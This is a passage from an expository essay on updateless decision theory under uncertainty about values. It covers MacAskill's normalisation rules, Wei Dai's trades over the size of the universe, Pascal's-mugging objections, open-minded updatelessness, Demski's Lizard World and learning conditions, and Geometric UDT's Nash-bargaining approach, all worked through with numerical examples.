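MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing an unchosen option can reverse the choice made by rules like theirs, and they are unsure how serious this is. Their rule also gives each option a size, so that splitting one option into two makes no difference, and one could give destruction a very small size so that it counts for very little. But somebody has to choose the sizes, which is harder in UDT because its options are whole policies, most of which are absurd.

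One could instead equalise the variance over all conceivable options. Suppose the easy and hard values are mirror images, as with an agent that will turn out to want either lollipops or paperclips, and the list of conceivable options treats the two goods alike. Then a lollipop is worth one paperclip, so the original figures stand and the agent gives up the resources. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone could apply this rule in practice, since nobody can survey every conceivable option.

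So the agent might be indifferent, refuse the deal or give up resources, depending on details of the rule that have little to do with what the agent values. MacAskill and colleagues also intend the variance rule only for theories that cannot be compared. They remark that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. Whether an agent should equalise anything in the one-agent deal therefore depends on whether its resources really do little good by the hard values, or whether the figure of 1 only reflects a choice of units.

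Equalising stakes separately for each decision can also do harm. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that methods which avoid comparing theories, including the variance rule, sometimes recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent has any credence in. For example, suppose an agent divides its credence equally among three theories and receives three offers. Each offer is a loss of 10 according to a different theory and a gain of 1 according to the other two. If the agent equalises the stakes for each offer separately, two theories always outweigh one, so it accepts all three offers and loses 8 according to every theory.

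Choosing a whole policy avoids this particular trap. Each theory's scores for the eight possible policies have the same spread, so equalising the spreads changes nothing. Every acceptance lowers the total by 8, so the agent refuses all three offers. This counts in favour of UDT even without a common scale, because the agent that refuses does better by each theory's own standard.

### Deals over the size of the universe

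Wei Dai considered deals between a person's own values a decade before Ngo's note, in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014). He started from uncertainty about how much computation our universe can support. The amount matters greatly to a total utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible and so regards the unused resources of space as an enormous loss. It matters much less to someone concerned mainly with their family or neighbours.

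He used a model by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in which a morally uncertain person imagines a parliament whose delegates represent the theories they find plausible. Before anyone knows the size of the universe, the utilitarian delegates should be willing to trade votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. Suppose that the two sizes are equally likely, that the utilitarians and the delegates for neighbourly duties each start with half the votes, and that the value of votes is proportional to their number. Full control is worth 1 to the utilitarians in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, while to the other delegates it is worth 10 in either.

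| Arrangement | Expected value for utilitarians | Expected value for neighbourly duties |
|---|---|---|
| Half the votes each in both universes | 250.25 | 5 |
| Utilitarians have no votes in a small universe and 90% in a large one | 450 | 5.5 |

Both sides gain, so we can see that the trade is an improvement without comparing their units, as with the lollipops and paperclips. This doesn't settle the terms of the trade, since many other divisions of the votes would also benefit both. But if the universe then turns out to be small, the person should stop giving any weight to total utilitarianism, however plausible they still find it. Wei Dai later summarised the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* as a case for behaving as if the deal had been made, and added that a total utilitarian might reject it for various reasons.

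One reader of the puzzle objected that such deals bind people on the basis of evidence they have since discarded. He proposed that a person should honour only the contracts their delegates would have agreed to earlier if they had known what the person knows now. Delegates who know that the universe is small have no reason to trade, and this removes the puzzle. It also removes the gains in the table, because delegates who know that the universe is large won't trade either. The proposal is in effect updateful, and it leaves both sides worse off by their own earlier estimates.

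Someone who can compare the two theories on a common scale doesn't need the deal. If the figures above are comparable, neighbourly duties outweigh utilitarianism by 10 to 1 in a small universe, and utilitarianism outweighs them by 1,000 to 10 in a large one, even for someone who updates first. These trades matter only to someone who gives each theory a fixed share of influence regardless of the stakes.

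### Whether such an agent is easy to exploit

Soto objected that an agent of this kind falls victim to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain persuades somebody to hand over their wallet. The enormous gains here come from worlds in which the agent cares a lot about things that are easy to achieve. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a million to values by which its resources are worth a billion, and almost all the rest to values by which they are worth 1. If the predictor makes the same offer as before, giving up the resources adds 1,000 to expected utility and subtracts slightly less than 1. The agent will almost certainly lose everything it has for the sake of values it never had much reason to think were its own.

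Ngo replied that some muggings are acceptable, such as the lollipop deal, but agreed that others are absurd. It would be "nuts" to give all our resources to a pain maximiser who demanded them because pain is much easier to create than pleasure in our world. It would be equally absurd to pay somebody because they would have offered a good deal if 1 + 1 had been 3. But he didn't think that accepting some muggings means accepting all of them.

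The pain example supports his argument better than he showed. With the figures from the lollipop deal, a pleasure maximiser that counts each unit of pain as −1 expects 1 − 10 = −9 without a deal in the world where pain is easy, and 10 − 1 = 9 in the world where pleasure is easy, for an average of 0. With the deal it expects −20 and +20, which also averages 0. The pleasure maximiser and the pain maximiser want opposite things, so whatever one gains from a deal the other loses. If the pleasure maximiser minds pain more than it likes pleasure, it does strictly worse by joining. UDT therefore gives it no reason to give up resources, and it can refuse without any special beliefs.

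This defence is weaker when both values belong to one agent. Suppose the agent gives a one-in-a-million chance to the hypothesis that pain is good, and a predictor offers to create a vast amount of pain in the world where that is true, in return for resources. If the rival hypothesis, that pain is bad, applies only to its own world, the deal is a very small loss under that hypothesis and the agent accepts. If it also counts pain as bad in worlds where pain is good, the deal is a vast loss under a hypothesis with nearly all the prior probability, so the agent refuses. Such nosy values protect the agent from exploitation here, although they stopped Demski's machine from learning.

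Soto replied to Ngo that any agent that only maximises expected value will take every such bet its beliefs support. He thought that ruling out the extreme beliefs that lead agents to give up absurd amounts of resources, on the grounds that no sensible agent has them, would only hide the problem in the theory of how agents form beliefs. He also doubted that real agents avoid bad bets this way. He seems right about the agent that believes pain in other worlds is none of its concern, since its arithmetic is correct and UDT has no rule that makes one chance in a million too high a probability.

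Besides its beliefs, an agent can adjust how it compares utilities across hypotheses. If it applies Lockhart's rule to the two policies of giving up resources and refusing, a hypothesis with one chance in a million gets a millionth of the influence, however large the utilities it assigns, so the agent keeps its resources. But it then also ignores large differences in stakes when they are real.

Soto saw no sharp line between the muggings that seem acceptable and those that don't. He suggested that people's unease about them might come from risk aversion, or from a need for robustness that expected value doesn't capture. A common scale can limit how much an agent gives up for improbable values, but some cases that cause this unease remain. If the easy values had a prior probability of 0.6, an agent following Lockhart's rule would still give up everything after conclusive evidence that it has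 the hard ones.

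## Whether an updateless agent should revise its prior

An agent that gives up everything for the easy values because they had a prior probability of 0.6 is relying on a number it settled on before it had observed anything. If the right values are a fact about the world, as in Demski's enlarged worlds, then the prior includes uncertainty about values, and an agent that never revises its prior keeps the weight it first gave each value hypothesis. This does no harm while the branches are separate, since the best policy then matches Bayesian updating, but it matters when deals or nosy neighbours link the branches.

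*Geometric UDT* frames the problem as uncertainty about values, but Demski believed one could restate all of it as uncertainty about the correct prior. A reader asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values. Priors and values are at least hard to separate, because changing a hypothesis's prior affects the choice of policy in the same way as rescaling its utilities.

### Possibilities the agent hadn't thought of

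In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin considered an agent that has committed to a policy and then thinks of a possibility that its prior left out altogether. For example, a player might discover a crucial rule halfway through a board game. They worried that early AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals did, and so before they had thought of everything relevant.

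A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. It never contradicts itself, but its plan may be bad, or even impossible if the new rule forbids the next move. An open-minded agent revises its prior, giving the new possibility the probability it now thinks it should have assigned at the start. It then adopts the best policy under the revised prior, choosing only among policies that fit what it has already done.

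Revising a prior after thinking of a new hypothesis is different from updating on an observation. Suppose an agent has seen tails in the counterfactual mugging and only then thinks of No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused Omega. If the agent decides that No-mega deserved a prior probability of 0.4, it stops paying, because paying is the better policy only if that probability is below about 0.33. But it doesn't reduce the weight of the heads branch in response to seeing tails. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* noted that an agent that conditioned on its observations would lose some of the benefits of updatelessness and become easy to exploit.

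Macé and colleagues analyse a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The other driver moves first, but he can predict Alice's whole policy perfectly and chooses his best response to it. Alice scores 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he swerves, so she adopts that policy. Then she sees him dare. It occurs to her for the first time that he may be crazy and dare whatever her policy is. The last two columns show her expected utility if her prior should have given the crazy driver a probability of 0.05 or 0.5.

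| What Alice does on seeing him dare | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Open-minded Alice swerves if the revised prior is above 0.1. With a revised prior of 0.05, she dares and is certain to crash, because a normal driver would have predicted this and swerved. An updateful Alice would swerve in either case, because once the other driver has dared, she loses 1 by swerving and 10 by daring.

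An open-minded agent can be exploited. If Alice would swerve after thinking of crazy drivers, a normal driver can dare to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues define a second kind of open-minded agent, which keeps its old policy whenever revising it would allow this sort of exploitation. They prefer the first kind, because the second also crashes into drivers who really are crazy. When a commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, Macé and colleagues replied that the open-minded agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. This is true under Alice's revised prior, which seems the right one to use, since swerving scored lower under her old prior only because that prior left out the crazy driver.

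It is less clear how an agent should choose the revised prior. A popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If the gardening machine assigns probability 0.6 to its owner wanting a wild garden and 0.4 to a tidy one, then thinks of a vegetable plot and assigns it 0.25, the other two fall to 0.45 and 0.3. Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who deny that this can be a general rule, because a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. For example, an owner who might want vegetables may also be practical and prefer the rest of the garden tidy.

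They left open whether agents should also be open-minded about values. Their method at least offers a way to handle values that an agent couldn't have described at first. For example, a machine that had no concept of property when it was switched on could add socialism later, with the weight it should have had from the start. But they also say an agent might prefer to become closed-minded if it expects that staying open-minded would give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Parfit's young Russian, for example, expected to acquire preferences he didn't endorse.

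An agent may also list the right hypotheses but give them the wrong weights. One of the authors commented a year later that they had meant to allow for this too, by letting an agent revise its prior after reflecting on the principles for setting priors.

### The same coin every week

Demski defended and extended the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He begins with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega comes back the next week, asks for another $100, and explains that it is using the same coin toss. Omega will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

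UDT pays every time. Each payment has a prior expected gain of $4,950 and the gains add up, so always paying is better than never paying, just as paying was better than refusing in the original choice. Demski suspected that by the hundredth week, after losing $10,000, many people would feel they were wasting money on a world that never existed. For those who wouldn't feel this way, he replaced the coin with a binary digit of π.

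Wei Dai thought UDT's behaviour in this example was fine, and another reader saw no real difference between the example and a single mugging paid in instalments. They seem right. The agent knows no more about the coin in the hundredth week than in the first, so if it should refuse to pay in the hundredth, it is hard to see why it should ever have paid. Demski conceded that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and that his next example was stronger.

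### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They will reward an agent whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would, except in responding to this incentive. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses, although it knows it will never meet a lizard.

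If l is the prior probability of Lizard World and R is the reward in dollars, the agent refuses when

l × R > (1 − l) × 4,950.

If l is 1/2, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If l is one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion, but the definition of a prior doesn't rule out a reward that large. More evidence that this is Earth makes no difference, because the agent is already certain of it.

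Demski argues that the usual claim that UDT solves the counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent's prior matches the problem as described. A realistic agent would instead have gathered evidence over time that it now faces Omega, and for UDT to succeed, the agent's prior would have to contain nothing else that could sway its decision. To learn about an unfamiliar world, the agent needs a broad prior, such as the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and more to the simpler ones. Such a prior contains many strange worlds, and some of them may reward or punish what the agent does here. UDT's success therefore depends on the agent having learned which problem it faces, but its decisions may still depend on worlds it has ruled out.

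Wei Dai objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble. A Bayesian who gives a high probability to a God who rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat an apple. Demski answered that updateful agents have better defences, because evidence can lower the probability of such a God and a designer can train the agent to have sensible expectations. In UDT, only the prior probability of Lizard World counts, and feedback doesn't change it. Demski's reply holds for gods who leave some evidence, but a Bayesian also has to rely on the prior for a God who never shows himself before death.

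Another reader suggested that worlds that reward refusing might cancel out worlds that reward paying. Demski admitted he had overstated how likely the problem was, but doubted that everything would cancel. When the rewards are large, they would have to balance very closely. Suppose each kind of world has a prior probability of one in a million, and the reward is $1 trillion for refusing and $990 billion for paying. The difference is still worth $10,000 in expectation, which is more than Omega's offer.

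### Two conditions for learning

Demski stated two conditions that an agent might have to meet to learn. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ the result of updating P₀ on everything the agent has observed by step n.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases monotonically without bound.

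Learning-UDT requires the agent to eventually act as UDT recommends under its original prior (n = 0) and under every later set of beliefs. This is possible only if those recommendations eventually agree. In the weekly mugging, UDT recommends paying every week under P₀ but refusing every week under P₁, which includes the fact that the coin landed tails, so no agent can meet the condition. In effect, Learning-UDT keeps the decision rule and restricts the prior, so that what happens in one branch can't depend forever on what the agent does in another.

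Eventual Learning changes the rule instead. The agent acts on old beliefs, but those beliefs eventually include every fact. For example, let f(t) be t/10, rounded down. In the weekly mugging, the agent uses P₀ for the first nine weeks and pays $900 in total. In the tenth week it starts using P₁ and refuses from then on. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because its working beliefs never include the current toss. They do eventually include plenty of evidence that Omega keeps its word, and Demski wanted this combination. The lizards also lose their influence once the agent's working beliefs include the fact that it is on Earth.

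He used Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, but he didn't fully endorse it as a requirement of rationality. He left open whether some broad prior would let an ordinary UDT agent learn and still pay in muggings with fresh coins. Neither condition limits how long learning may take. A machine could satisfy Eventual Learning and still fill the universe with rainbows in its first week, before learning that people valued puppies.

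### Two candidates for the right prior

Demski's main argument comes in a dialogue with an imaginary critic. Demski supposes that we know the correct human utility function and can build a working UDT machine, so we only have to choose its prior. The critic recommends our own prior, because a broader one would make the machine sacrifice things we care about for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and one that included too much knowledge would make it miss deals we would endorse.

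But we don't know exactly what our own prior is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the machine could find out which is ours. If it gives each a probability of one half and stays updateless about which is right, the wrong candidate could lead it to do something catastrophic by the standard of the right one. The critic agrees that the machine should find out which prior is ours and use that one. Demski replies that we, like the machine, are still working out which prior is correct, so we should also revise ours as we learn more. He thinks "our own beliefs" doesn't quite describe what we are looking for, and prefers to speak of the beliefs we endorse as a norm.

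Slepnev didn't see why this required any revision. In his example, one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long calculation will reveal which is which. If a UDT agent has time, it does the calculation and opens the right envelope. Otherwise it leaves both closed, since opening one at random loses $4,950 on average. The agent can do this with a fixed prior under which the $100 is in whichever envelope the calculation identifies.

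Demski agreed that such cases cause no trouble, and in reply gave both versions of the puppies and rainbows example. He thought uncertainty about priors works the same way. UDT can learn which prior is correct if each candidate's evaluation depends only on what the agent does when that candidate is correct, but a nosy candidate spoils the learning. Slepnev couldn't see how a nosy hypothesis about the envelopes would make sense, since it would have to place the $100 in the left envelope even in the world where the right one contains it. Demski said his argument doesn't need such hypotheses to make sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning.

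Lizard World is a better example than the envelopes. Suppose the lizards pay $100,000 to an agent that would refuse every mugging on Earth, whatever it learned there. One candidate prior gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million, and the other gives it one half. Averaged over the two candidates, its probability is about 1/4, so always refusing is worth about $25,000 and always paying about $3,700. Paying only after discovering that the first candidate is our prior is worth about $2,500, because it forfeits the lizards' reward. The machine therefore refuses even after that discovery, although under our prior paying is worth about $4,950 and refusing about 10 cents.

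### Whether the agent must trust its first prior

The critic objects to two ways of letting the agent escape such calculations. If the agent updates, it will sometimes regret in advance what it will later do, which gives it a reason to make itself updateless. If a designer instead excludes Lizard World from the prior, the designer is advising the agent to be deluded, unless Lizard World is also ruled out in reality.

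Demski conceded for the sake of argument that such worlds are possible. He answered the charge about self-modification by pointing out that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unmodified either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched some results of this kind. He thought an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself, because if he could see that UDT has trouble learning, so could the agent.

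The critic argues that UDT departs from the best action in the actual branch only when it has a good reason. Demski replied that a reason can look good according to the prior without being good. When we describe a counterfactual mugging, we stipulate that the coin is fair, and the advantage of paying depends on this stipulation, but nothing guarantees that an agent's prior is accurate.

The critic objects that the agent can judge other beliefs only by its own prior, and by that standard none will look more useful. Demski answered that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write down in full. Alice can consider Bob's beliefs more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of her own future beliefs. The critic replies that Bayesian theory already allows for this. If Alice trusts Bob completely, her probability for X, given that Bob's is y, is also y, so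 she can treat his beliefs as evidence and keep her prior. Demski objected that her prior would then have to include every set of beliefs Bob might have, which may be impossible if his beliefs are as large and complicated as hers.

This last point supports revision for agents with limited minds. It supports revision less strongly for an agent that could consider all the possibilities, because that agent might still do better, as judged by its own prior, if it refused to revise. Demski was uneasy about treating UDT as an ideal that limited agents merely approximate, but his argument about size does not refute that view.

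Wei Dai thought the difficulty had more to do with philosophy than with learning. He wasn't sure that priors are subjective, and thought that working out what they should contain was part of philosophy. A reasonable prior would presumably give very little probability to gods who interfere with our choices. Demski accepted that the two subjects were closely related. Open-minded updatelessness already allows for Wei Dai's view if agents may revise their priors when they discover better principles. However, the machine in Demski's argument learns our prior at least partly by observing people, so one can't always separate reflection from learning.

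### Choosing what to be updateless about

Soto argued in 2024 that agents face a trade-off for every piece of information. Learning a digit of π may help in many calculations, but an agent that lets the digit guide all its choices can't take part in deals that depend on its ignoring the digit. Many theories lie between complete updatelessness and complete updating, and update on some things but not others. Soto thought no rule could pick the best one independently of an agent's beliefs, because an agent has to guess which facts it will need and which deals it will meet, and agents with different priors will guess differently. He saw open-minded updatelessness as a way to explore which partial commitments look safe given what we know now, but he didn't think it removed the trade-off.

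A reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposed that an agent keep its prior about physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent would pay in muggings that depend on a coin and eventually stop paying in those that depend on a digit of π. Whether it would learn its values depends on the value-learning procedure. What a garden's owner likes is a physical fact, so the agent would stay updateless about it. If V runs a copy of the agent thinking about ethics, the copy's conclusion is a logical fact, so the agent would learn it. This seems wrong for the gardening machine, which should be at least as willing to learn what its owner likes as what the copy concludes.

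Demski hoped instead to treat some occasions differently from others. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. The table compares the average of the agent's final wealth in the two branches with the product of those two amounts.

| Times it pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
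| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average pays all five times and ends with nothing on tails. One that maximises the product pays twice, so it gets some of the benefit of updatelessness without ruining itself in either branch. A reader objected that on any single occasion the agent must still either pay or refuse, so the trade-off is just as severe. Demski replied that his view was mainly about repeated situations. He took the product from bargaining theory and admitted that the calculation was hand-wavy. He later described the essay as mostly motivation, without a concrete proposal, and wrote *Geometric UDT* to supply one.

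## Bargaining between possible values

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski has an agent choose its policy as though its value hypotheses were people trying to reach an agreement. Before observing anything, the agent works out which policy would be a fair deal for all the hypotheses, then follows it. Demski had described a similar goal in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). He hoped to use bargaining theory to design AI systems that serve several people with different values, without causing an outcome that any of them would consider catastrophic.

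### Nash's bargaining solution

Demski uses a bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The rule starts from what each party would get without an agreement, which *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes as the best outcome each agent could get by working alone. This is often called the threat point. Demski calls it the BATNA, for "best alternative to negotiated agreement", and this section calls it the default. A party's gain is how much more an agreement gives it than the default does. Among the agreements that leave nobody below the default, Nash's solution is the one with the largest product of gains.

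Suppose Ann's default is 2 and Ben's is 5. One agreement gives Ann 6 and Ben 7, and another gives Ann 4 and Ben 10. The products of their gains over the defaults are 4 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 5 = 10, so they should take the second agreement. Tripling all of Ann's figures triples both products, so the choice stays the same. Adding an option that nobody would take doesn't change the choice either, as long as the default stays the same, though it did affect the rules that equalise the range or variance of each theory's scores. Nash proved that no other rule has both properties while also treating the parties alike and leaving no available gain unclaimed.

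Nash's bargaining rule suits an agent that has no common scale for its candidate values. Demski says he picked it mostly out of habit, and that other bargaining solutions might work as well.

### From hypotheses to a policy

Geometric UDT has three steps:

1. Split the prior into value hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Write E(u | Hᵢ, f) for the expected utility of policy f if hypothesis Hᵢ is true.
2. Take as the default the policy b that an updateful agent would follow.
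3. Choose the policy f that maximises the product, over all the hypotheses, of the gains E(u | Hᵢ, f) − E(u | Hᵢ, b).

Demski suggests defining the updateful agent by either ordinary evidential decision theory or Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to the revised probabilities and acting as if it were true. Under both definitions, a hypothesis influences the default more as the evidence for it grows. The default also guarantees that if people value puppies, they do at least as well by that standard as they would have with an updateful machine.

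He also gives a weighted version, in which the agent raises each gain to the power of that hypothesis's prior probability before multiplying. With priors of 0.2 and 0.8, it maximises (first gain)^0.2 × (second gain)^0.8.

In the second version of puppies and rainbows, where each hypothesis cares equally about both worlds, plain UDT made only rainbows. The updateful default is to make what people value, which is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis.

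| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Gains over the default | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Make what people don't value | 90 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | +90 and −100 | −9,000 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | −90 and +100 | −9,000 |

Even if the machine can divide a world between puppies and rainbows, no policy improves on the default under both hypotheses, because every extra puppy takes resources from rainbows. The bargain therefore rules out making only rainbows.

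The bargain doesn't require the machine to make what people value. The reversed policy ties with the default, so the machine may fill puppy-world with rainbows if it would have filled rainbow-world with puppies. It may also make half of each in both worlds, whatever it learns about people. Demski says that the bargain, unlike plain UDT, can't completely ignore the correct value hypothesis. That is true of the scores, but people who value puppies would get none under the reversed policy. The designer could break the tie by telling the machine to keep the default unless another policy beats it.

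The tie also disappears if people care even slightly less about the other world than about their own. Let w be the weight each hypothesis gives to the other world. Suppose the machine devotes a share s of puppy-world to rainbows and a share t of rainbow-world to puppies. The gains over the default are then

90 × (wt − s) under the puppy hypothesis and 100 × (ws − t) under the rainbow hypothesis.

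For neither to be negative, s must be at most wt and t at most ws, so s must be at most w²s. If w is below 1, s and t must therefore both be zero, which means that the machine makes exactly what people value. Plain UDT stopped learning once w passed 0.9, or 0.36 if rainbows were worth 250. Under the bargain, the machine learns for every w below 1, however much rainbows are worth, because the 90 and the 100 are only multipliers.

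### A case with something to trade

In both of Demski's versions, the default leaves nothing to trade, but in a constructed case both hypotheses can gain. Both worlds again count equally under each hypothesis, but each world's resources are better suited to making what people in the other world value. Puppy-world can produce 90 units of value in puppies or 300 in rainbows, and rainbow-world can produce 100 in rainbows or 300 in puppies. If the machine makes what people in each world value, the puppy hypothesis scores 90 and the rainbow hypothesis scores 100. If it swaps production, each scores 300. The gains are 210 and 200, and their product, 42,000, is higher than under any other policy.

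With even odds, plain UDT also swaps, because swapping is worth 300 on average and making only rainbows is worth 200. The two rules give different results when one hypothesis is unlikely. The table shows the results if the puppy hypothesis has a prior of 0.2 and the machine can divide each world in any way.

| Rule | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Expected utility by the prior |
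|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful default | 90 | 100 | 98 |
| Plain UDT | 0 | 400 | 320 |
| Geometric UDT | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Geometric UDT, weighted | 252 | 316 | 303.2 |

Plain UDT makes only rainbows. The prior doesn't affect the unweighted bargain here, because the machine will learn for certain which world it is in and the default is the same whatever the odds. The weighted bargain favors the more probable hypothesis, using 16% of rainbow-world for rainbows and the rest for puppies.

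Under a swap, people who value puppies live among rainbows, so they benefit only if they actually care about puppies in a world other than their own. If the machine's value-learning procedure had wrongly classified them as nosy neighbours, they would get nothing they value, while the updateful machine would have given them 90. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the procedure describes each candidate.

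For the same reason, an agent that bargains between its possible values is cautious about making sacrifices for values it might have had. In the one-agent deal, a predictor would double resources worth 100 under the easy values if the agent gave up resources worth 1 under the hard values. Plain UDT accepts this deal, but the bargaining agent refuses it because giving up the resources would make the outcome worse than the default under the hard values. The bargaining agent does accept trades like the one between lollipops and paperclips, in which each side expects to gain by its own standard.

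### The same policy under another prior

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better under one hypothesis and at least as good under all the rest. The bargained policy is Pareto-optimal whenever some policy yields a gain under every hypothesis. If it were not, the agent could increase the product of the gains by raising one without lowering the others. The updateless default is often not Pareto-optimal, as the swap shows.

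Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility for some set of weights on the hypotheses. This result is called the complete class theorem, and Abraham Wald proved the original versions in the 1940s for statistical decisions. The case of two hypotheses can be shown on a graph, where each policy is a point whose coordinates are its scores under the two hypotheses. If the agent can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a convex region. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's upper-right edge, where one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the weights, and no point in the region has a higher weighted total than those on the line.

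In the second version of puppies and rainbows, the weights are 10/19 for puppies and 9/19 for rainbows. The default is then worth 10/19 × 90 + 9/19 × 100, or about 94.7. Making only rainbows is worth 9/19 × 200, also about 94.7, and so is each of the other two policies. A plain UDT agent with these weights as its prior could therefore choose the bargained policy, but it could also make only rainbows.

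If people care slightly less about the other world, the new prior does select the policy of making what people value. When w is 0.95, plain UDT with even odds makes only rainbows, but it makes what people value if the prior on puppies is between about 0.514 and 0.539. In this case, whether the machine learns depends on raising that prior from 0.5 by less than two percentage points.

Demski calls the original probabilities the honest prior and the bargained weights the fair prior. The fair prior isn't a better estimate of what people value than the honest prior. If the machine can shift resources smoothly from one good to the other, the weighted bargain weights each hypothesis in proportion to its honest probability divided by its gain. This favours hypotheses that have gained little, and in the weighted swap it raises the weight on puppies from 0.2 to 0.25. Since the gains depend on all the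 policies available, a new opportunity to trade could change the fair prior even if the agent learned nothing about people from it.

Geometric UDT takes its name from Scott Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality, which also uses products where the standard theory uses averages. Demski describes the connection as weak and says that his chosen policy, unlike geometric rationality, satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility.

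So uncertainty about values still reduces to one utility function, although its weights now come from the bargain. The agent starts from what ordinary updating would do and departs from it only when no hypothesis loses by the change. This guarantees each hypothesis a minimum score, but sometimes the best way to exceed that minimum is to ignore what people turn out to value. If returns diminish, as in the earlier square-root example, and both hypotheses are fully nosy, the bargain is half puppies and half rainbows in each world, whatever the machine learns. The hypotheses then score about 127 and 141, compared with 90 and 100 under the default. Plain UDT also chose a fixed mixture, with 45% puppies.

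### What the bargain costs

In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, the reader who defended making only rainbows saw no reason to give up expected utility calculated from one's own prior. Bargaining lowers it by 5 points out of 100 in the second version. Demski replied that the bargain is better by people's true values, whatever those are. That is true compared with the updateful default, but not compared with plain UDT, which serves nosy rainbow values better than the bargain does.

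Demski mentioned another possible defence, though he had not been relying on it: Knightian uncertainty, which one declines to express as exact probabilities. An agent with no probabilities for its value hypotheses might rank policies by their worst score, and would then prefer the default's 90 to the 0 it risks by making only rainbows. But finding the worst score requires comparing puppies with rainbows on a common scale, which the product of gains does not.

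The choice of default can bring that comparison back in. Take the first version of puppies and rainbows, with a signal that is right 80% of the time. If somebody multiplies all the puppy scores by five, an updateful agent that maximises expected utility always makes puppies. With that policy as the default, the puppy hypothesis already has its highest possible score. Any change that raises the rainbow hypothesis's score would lower it, so the machine keeps making puppies. Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it makes what people value 68% of the time in either world, whatever the units. Following the signal raises this to 80% in both worlds, so the bargain has the machine follow the signal. Thompson sampling therefore seems the better default when evidence is inconclusive.

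Another commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the first version, where neither hypothesis is nosy, making the opposite of what people value loses 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other. The product is +9,000, so the formula, taken literally, selects the worst policy available. The commenter thought one could easily assume the problem away, and restricting the choice to policies that leave no hypothesis below the default does remove it. Nash's solution already includes this restriction, and Demski's claim that the bargain can only raise each hypothesis's score depends on it.

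The same commenter worried that gains below 1 would give improbable hypotheses too much influence in the weighted version, since 0.01^0.1 is about 0.63 while 0.01^0.9 is about 0.016. This seems mistaken, because the more probable hypothesis has more influence whatever the size of the gains. Halving a gain multiplies the product by 0.5^p, where p is the hypothesis's probability, whether the gain falls from 200 to 100 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

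### Opposed hypotheses

Demski himself raised the problem of hypotheses that are exact opposites. Suppose a designer adds two hypotheses to the swap case: that people want the sky as bright as possible, and that they want it as dark as possible. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so an acceptable policy must leave both at zero. The product for the swap is then 210 × 200 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the default, so the machine has no reason to prefer the swap, even though each of the original hypotheses would gain at least 200 points from it. A reader asked whether one conflicting pair is enough to make the whole method fail, and Demski confirmed that it is, unless he had made an error.

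A simple repair for this case is to hold the opposed pair at the default and maximise the product of the remaining gains. This fails if one of the opposed hypotheses is also part of the trade. If the designer adds a hypothesis under which puppies are exactly as bad as they are good under the puppy hypothesis, any policy that raises utility under one lowers it under the other. That makes the swap unacceptable, even if the new hypothesis has a probability of one in a million. Weighting by probability doesn't help, because the restriction on losses applies to every hypothesis, however improbable.

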